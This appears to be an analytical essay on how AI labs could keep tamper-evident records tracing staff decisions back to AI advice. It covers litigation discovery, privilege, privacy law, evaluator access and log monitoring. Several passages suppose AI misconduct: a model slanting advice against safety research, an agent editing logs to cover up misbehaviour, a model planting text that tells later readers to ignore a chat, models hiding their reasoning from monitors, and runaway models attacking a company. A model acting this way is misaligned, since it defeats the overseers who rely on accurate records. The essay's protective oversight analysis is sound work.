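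Stein upheld the order to produce all 20 million logs in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards the court relied on. The sample was a small fraction of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the publishers could use the material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

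In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI has rejected an earlier accusation that it destroyed data. By early November the case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

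These were customers' chats, while a lab's record would cover its own staff, but the same case also involved OpenAI's internal documents. In October 2025 Wang ordered the company to hand over emails and workplace Slack messages, including some about deleting a collection of pirated books. She rejected most of OpenAI's confidentiality claims because the documents didn't qualify as legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The March order also covered parts of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

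A decision-provenance record would be even more useful to someone suing a lab, because it would already connect a harmful decision to the people and advice behind it. A lab's lawyers might therefore recommend keeping as little as possible. But if B's memo led to a lawsuit, the lab could not show without a record that the committee had weighed the advice carefully, and deleting relevant chats after the lawsuit began could bring penalties.

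### Privilege and the Heppner ruling

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, so lawyers can use it to keep some conversations out of court. In February 2026, a federal court in New York decided whether this privilege covers a defendant's chats with a public AI service. The judge believed it was the first US ruling on the question.

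Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on possible defences, which he later shared with defence lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them.

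The judge gave several reasons. Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their chats and might disclose them to others. He had also acted without instructions from a lawyer. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged, and typing a lawyer's advice into Claude gave up any privilege it had. A related protection for lawyers' preparatory work didn't apply either, because the lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reflect their strategy at the time.

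Some of this reasoning fits a lab poorly, because staff who use their employer's model on internal systems aren't disclosing anything to an outside company. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* also notes that courts may treat business tools with confidentiality guarantees differently. But the model still isn't a lawyer, and Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's logic extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

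Rakoff left open the possibility that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, the model might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent, which could have protected the chats. This gives a lab a reason to route sensitive questions, such as whether it must report a failed safety test, through its legal department. The chats would be safer from opponents in court, but the lab might refuse to show them to an auditor. This arrangement would do little to protect A's question about staffing, because privilege covers legal advice and A wanted a ranking of research projects.

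The ruling also weakens the case for using a personal account to avoid scrutiny. Heppner's chats were on a public AI service, and the FBI still obtained the documents that came from them.

### What the law owes the staff

Employees' chats with a model contain more than the employer needs to know. Someone might ask about a research budget and then, in the same chat, about a medical condition or how to handle a difficult manager. The newspapers suing OpenAI resisted handing over their own employees' chat logs because staff might have "entered sensitive information into their prompts", according to an OpenAI filing quoted in TagTeam's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*.

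European law limits what an employer can do with records of employees' AI conversations. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an employee's messages on an account meant for work. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go. The EU's data protection regulation also requires a specific purpose for collecting personal data and forbids keeping the data longer than that purpose requires, so the possibility of a future audit would be a weak justification for storing every chat indefinitely.

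US employers generally have more freedom to monitor their own systems. But since 2023, California, where several of the largest labs are based, has given employees of larger companies the right, with some exceptions, to see their personal data and request its deletion. A lab with offices in San Francisco and London might therefore have to keep different records for two people who worked on the same memo. An auditor could then trace a conversation through the San Francisco employee's records but not the London employee's.

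### Keeping some records longer than others

The Bank of England offers a model for protecting candour while keeping some records. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on another. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after a delay of eight years. Hansen and colleagues favour this kind of split because publicity can improve the prepared statements without stifling the earlier debate.

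A lab could use tiered retention, keeping different records for different lengths of time. It might delete ordinary chats after 90 days, keep chats linked to an important decision for five years, and keep the written statement behind that decision permanently. Staff could then explore half-formed ideas knowing that the lab would soon delete most of their chats.

A chat may be deleted before its importance becomes clear. If A consulted the model in March and B wrote the memo in August, the chat would be deleted before anyone linked it to the memo. The lab could reduce this problem by measuring the usual delay between advice and decision and setting the retention limit to match, but a longer limit would reassure staff less. Short retention also makes a misaligned model harder to catch if its advice takes effect slowly.

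A court can also suspend the deletion schedule. The 2025 order made OpenAI keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, so a lab can't promise staff that a chat will be deleted on a particular day. The later agreement was much narrower and covered only logs from listed accounts, but by then OpenAI had set aside several months of data.

### Sealed storage

The lab could also address the privacy objection by storing the chats where managers can't read them. It could encrypt the archive, require two people from different departments to approve each opening, and keep a permanent log of who looked at what. The amount of protection would then depend on the rules for auditors' access. These restrictions should reassure a researcher who fears a manager's curiosity more than a formal investigation.

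A court can still order a sealed archive to be opened, though, and sealing works only if staff trust it. Members of the Fed's committee spoke freely because they believed their words wouldn't be kept. After one unexpected disclosure at a lab, staff would have good reason to doubt the next promise of confidentiality. A sealed archive is also less useful for finding slow, repeated influence, because no single incident would justify opening it. Software could search it for patterns and release only totals, but someone would have to check that the software worked, preferably against some real conversations.

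### Summaries that hide individuals

An auditor looking for systematic influence often doesn't need names. A replay report could show how much more often one model ranked interpretability last than others did, without identifying A. The lab could replace each name with a code, so the auditor could still see which decisions came from the same manager and allow for their similarity.

Removing names is probably manageable. OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to anonymise 20 million chats. If 1,000 staff each had five chats a week, they would produce about 250,000 a year, which a lab could anonymise in about a day at OpenAI's rate. Setting up and checking the system would take longer, and internal chats may need more careful editing because they mention colleagues, projects and unreleased models.

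Removing too much information can make the data useless. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, reports that the publishers suing OpenAI alleged it had made the data it handed over unfit for analysis. Even a lab acting in good faith faces a trade-off. Project names may let colleagues recognise the people involved, but without them an auditor can't tell whether the model is biased against interpretability research.

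Replacing names with codes protects people poorly in small groups. A summary might record that "manager 17" asked which safety projects to cut shortly before the lab moved six interpretability researchers. Only a few managers could have asked that question, so colleagues who read the summary might work out who it was.

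## Who could inspect the records and what rules require

How much a lab should remove from a record depends on who will read it. Replacing A's name with "manager 17" hides little from the lab's safety staff, who know which managers oversee safety projects. It may hide more from an outside evaluator who has never met A. A regulator may not need to see individual decisions.

### What each reader could find out

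The lab's safety staff are best placed to find out whether A's chat led to the cut, because they can open the log, compare the drafts and ask A and B what they discussed at lunch. But they work for the people they would be checking. If they found that a model had misled the research director, they might have to report it to the director. Outside evaluators are freer to ask whether the model is biased against interpretability across the whole lab, and whether the safety staff's findings are correct. A regulator would mainly want to know whether the lab keeps the records it has promised to keep.

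| Access | Safety staff | Outside evaluators | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Whether A's chat fed into B's memo | Whether the model's advice leans one way across the lab | Whether the lab broke a rule, and who knew |
| Random sample | What share of AI-informed decisions have recorded links | Whether the safety staff's findings hold up in the sampled cases | Whether the records exist and look complete |
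| Redacted | Little they don't already know | Whether the lab's argument works if the hidden evidence is as described | Whether the lab has a process |

When a lab gives an evaluator a sample of its records, it is much better to pick decisions at random and hand over everything connected with each one than to sample chats and memos separately. With a separate random tenth of each, the evaluator would have only a 1% chance of getting both ends of a given link. If the evaluator investigates 50 AI-informed decisions thoroughly and finds that staff had recorded the links for 30, coverage is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points.

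Redaction can change the impression a reader gets even when every remaining sentence is true. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

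### What outside evaluators can see now

METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind its ruling that Claude Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also interviewed key employees and had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions. METR could therefore examine the basis for at least one important decision, but the materials it lists don't include staff conversations with models.

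For the lighter October 2026 review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's internal report, with no conversation logs or separate decision documents. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

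METR had taken on that review before Anthropic offered it a much more generous arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, because the company wanted public accountability for decisions whose evidence it couldn't fully publish. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories, such as customer data, details of model architecture and anything covered by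 attorney-client privilege. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Whether this access includes A's chat depends on what the risk teams can open. Anthropic's August report has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, so its risk teams can presumably read at least some logs of staff working with Claude. They would have less reason to see a staffing memo like B's. METR could ask A about it, though, and a log search can't replace that. Under the privilege category, a lab could also keep sensitive questions out of METR's published findings by routing them through its lawyers.

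OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the programme the company announced on 16 November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to model checkpoints (saved versions from training), source code, test data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and can talk to staff.

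Apollo Research's work comes closest to the question of influence inside a lab. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, including during internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. So if A worked at OpenAI, A could tell Apollo about the lunch, but Apollo might be unable to report it.

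Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms of access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls Transluce's access "not comparable" to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models whose advice would matter most to an auditor. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

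| Arrangement | Staff's conversations with models | Documents behind decisions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Probably some | Probably those about model risk |
| METR's October 2026 review | None | The internal risk report only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Possibly, when it examines internal use | Records of interventions in training |
| METR at OpenAI | None named; monitoring records for one training run | None named |
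| Transluce at OpenAI | None named; training and evaluation transcripts | Safety case documents |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | None named; it studies models' internals | None named |

These evaluators look for models that misbehave, and a staff member taking a model's advice isn't evidence of misbehaviour. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. On that view, evaluators would have reason to inspect records of how staff use a model's advice, though they would have to negotiate for access.

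Public authorities can have less access than a nonprofit. After the nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a UK House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has a point, because fear of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the material but a much weaker reason not to show it to a committee in private. The material could still leak, and a decision-provenance record would contain employees' conversations as well as trade secrets.

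Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because outsiders who see only the verdict can't tell a good investigation from a friendly one. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An evaluator of AI advice couldn't publish A's chats, but could publish the method, the number of decisions examined and how often the lab refused a request.

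### What laws and voluntary commitments require

A duty to log how an AI system operates is different from a duty to explain a company's decision. A complete log of A's chat would satisfy a logging duty even if nobody could explain why six researchers moved.

The EU's AI Act contains both, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can also demand an explanation of the AI's role in it, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring decision provenance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

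Even then, they probably wouldn't cover A's chat. The high-risk list includes systems intended for decisions about promotion, dismissal or the allocation of work according to someone's personal traits, but A asked a general-purpose model to rank projects. If A had used a tool designed to pick which six people to move, the researchers would have had a stronger claim to an explanation.

The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code's safety chapter, a developer of the most capable models keeps track of the key decisions in its risk assessments and tells the EU's AI Office how it decided to go ahead with a model, including whether outsiders' input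 informed the decision. But a lab's own model isn't an outsider, so the lab could arguably describe the whole process without mentioning the model's advice.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must describe how they review those risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. If they redact a published document, they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions.

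SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cut to interpretability research wouldn't qualify, although it might make a later catastrophe harder to prevent. The Californian and European rules overlap enough that OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as both its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code.

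The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. But a pledge to bring in auditors doesn't by itself require a lab to record the AI advice that auditors would want to trace.

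Company policies can also help preserve records. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives two examples of misconduct involving business records: failing to keep records under a legal hold and using unapproved communication channels. An OpenAI manager who moved a work chat to a personal account might therefore break company rules. But a rule against losing records doesn't require anyone to record that a colleague's opinion came from a model, and neither do the EU and Californian laws, at least for a decision like the interpretability cut.

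### Making a record hard to alter

A lab that chose to keep such records would need to protect them from the people and models they describe. If A could edit the log, A could move interpretability up the ranking after the cut became controversial. An AI agent with broad access to the lab's systems might be able to do the same. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that labs should treat the systems that record AI output as security-critical infrastructure.

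The basic protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. Someone outside the research teams should control it, and neither the advising model nor any agent built on it should have the password. An administrator might still find a way to alter the records, so the lab also needs a way to detect changes.

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to find another text that produces the same one. To chain the entries together, software includes each fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

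fingerprint₂ = H(entry₂, fingerprint₁)

H is the hash function. Suppose the first entry is A's chat, the second is a note about the lunch and the third is B's memo. If someone later edits the chat, its fingerprint changes, which changes the note's fingerprint and then the memo's. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored fingerprints.

A person who controls the whole archive could recalculate every fingerprint. The lab can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as METR, every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the chats, but the outsider can later compare it with the archive. Anyone rewriting March's entries in August would also have to change the outsider's copy.

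Chaining can also work with deletion. If the lab deletes ordinary chats after 90 days, it can keep their fingerprints so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. The software should add a random secret to each chat before calculating its fingerprint, and delete the secret along with the chat. Otherwise, someone could guess the text of a short chat and use the fingerprint to confirm the guess.

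A matching hash proves only that an entry hasn't changed since the software recorded it. If A wrongly writes that the ranking was A's own idea, the chain will preserve that mistake. If West Midlands Police had hashed the email about the invented West Ham match on the day someone sent it, a matching hash would have shown only that the false claim hadn't been altered.

A hash also cannot reveal a chat that never entered the archive. Numbering the entries exposes later deletions, but not chats that the software skipped before numbering. The lab should compare the archive with a separate count, such as the number of conversations its model servers handled. If the servers handled 5,214 conversations last week and the archive has 5,198, someone needs to find out what happened to the other 16.

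An auditor can also plant test chats and check that they arrive in the records. If the software loses 1% of chats at random, planting 300 gives the auditor about a 95% chance of detecting the problem, because the chance that all 300 survive is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test would work badly if someone deliberately removed only chats about a particular release, unless some of the planted chats were about that release. The auditor also can't find conversations on personal phones by testing the lab's servers.

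### Having an AI read the logs

People can't compare every chat with every later document, because a year's 250,000 chats and 1,000 memos make 250 million pairs. An auditor would need software to choose which pairs to read. Anthropic already uses AI to monitor its models' work. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of AI agents, though it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts.

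Human review is a limited check on the AI's findings. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments (training environments are the simulated tasks in which a model learns), but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Staff had been producing environments faster than the company could vet them. A log reader that flagged hundreds of harmless chats could similarly overwhelm an auditor.

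Using the model that gave the advice, or a close relative, to read the logs adds a different problem. If a model ranks interpretability last because it puts too much weight on how slowly results arrive, it will probably find the same reasoning sensible when it reads A's chat. This can happen even if it doesn't recognise its own answer or try to protect itself. A misaligned model might do both, and could put text in its advice that tells a later reader to ignore the chat. The reading software therefore has to treat everything in a log as evidence, not instructions.

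A second reader is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two models each miss 20% of slanted chats and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If they miss the same chats, the pair still misses 20%, but the auditor is more confident in the result.

The lab could measure this by having people write slanted chats, mixing these with even-handed ones, and counting how many slanted chats each model caught. Evaluators already ask for similar evidence. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic how it had checked its monitors' accuracy. METR also warned that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests in Anthropic's report wouldn't make obvious. Someone reading the logs can't find a motive that the model never wrote down. Anthropic later discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised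 models for the content of their written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because such training could teach models to hide their actual reasoning.

Another company's model would probably be less likely to make the same errors as the lab's own, but few labs would send their staff's private chats to a competitor. A lab could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. That model might be less capable and miss subtle cases, and it could still share biases with the lab's own. Żatuchin found that models share a preference for AI-written text, which is a reason not to assume that another developer's model would judge the records differently.

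Outsiders also need to know what the model reading the logs was told to look for. METR read thousands of logs when it investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by runaway OpenAI models, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Cotra says METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts. If a model helps sort the evidence, a small change in the prompt could change which logs a person sees.

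People should read some of the chats that the AI cleared as well as those it flagged. If they read 300 cleared chats chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared chats have a problem that a careful reader would notice. But this check can't find a bias too slight to show in any single chat.

To detect that kind of bias, the lab should have the AI record which project the model ranked last in each chat, rather than judge whether A's chat was biased. Ordinary software could then count the results across all the chats, and a person can check a sample of the entries in seconds. Even the model that gave the advice could do this fairly safely, since it would only have to copy its ranking correctly.
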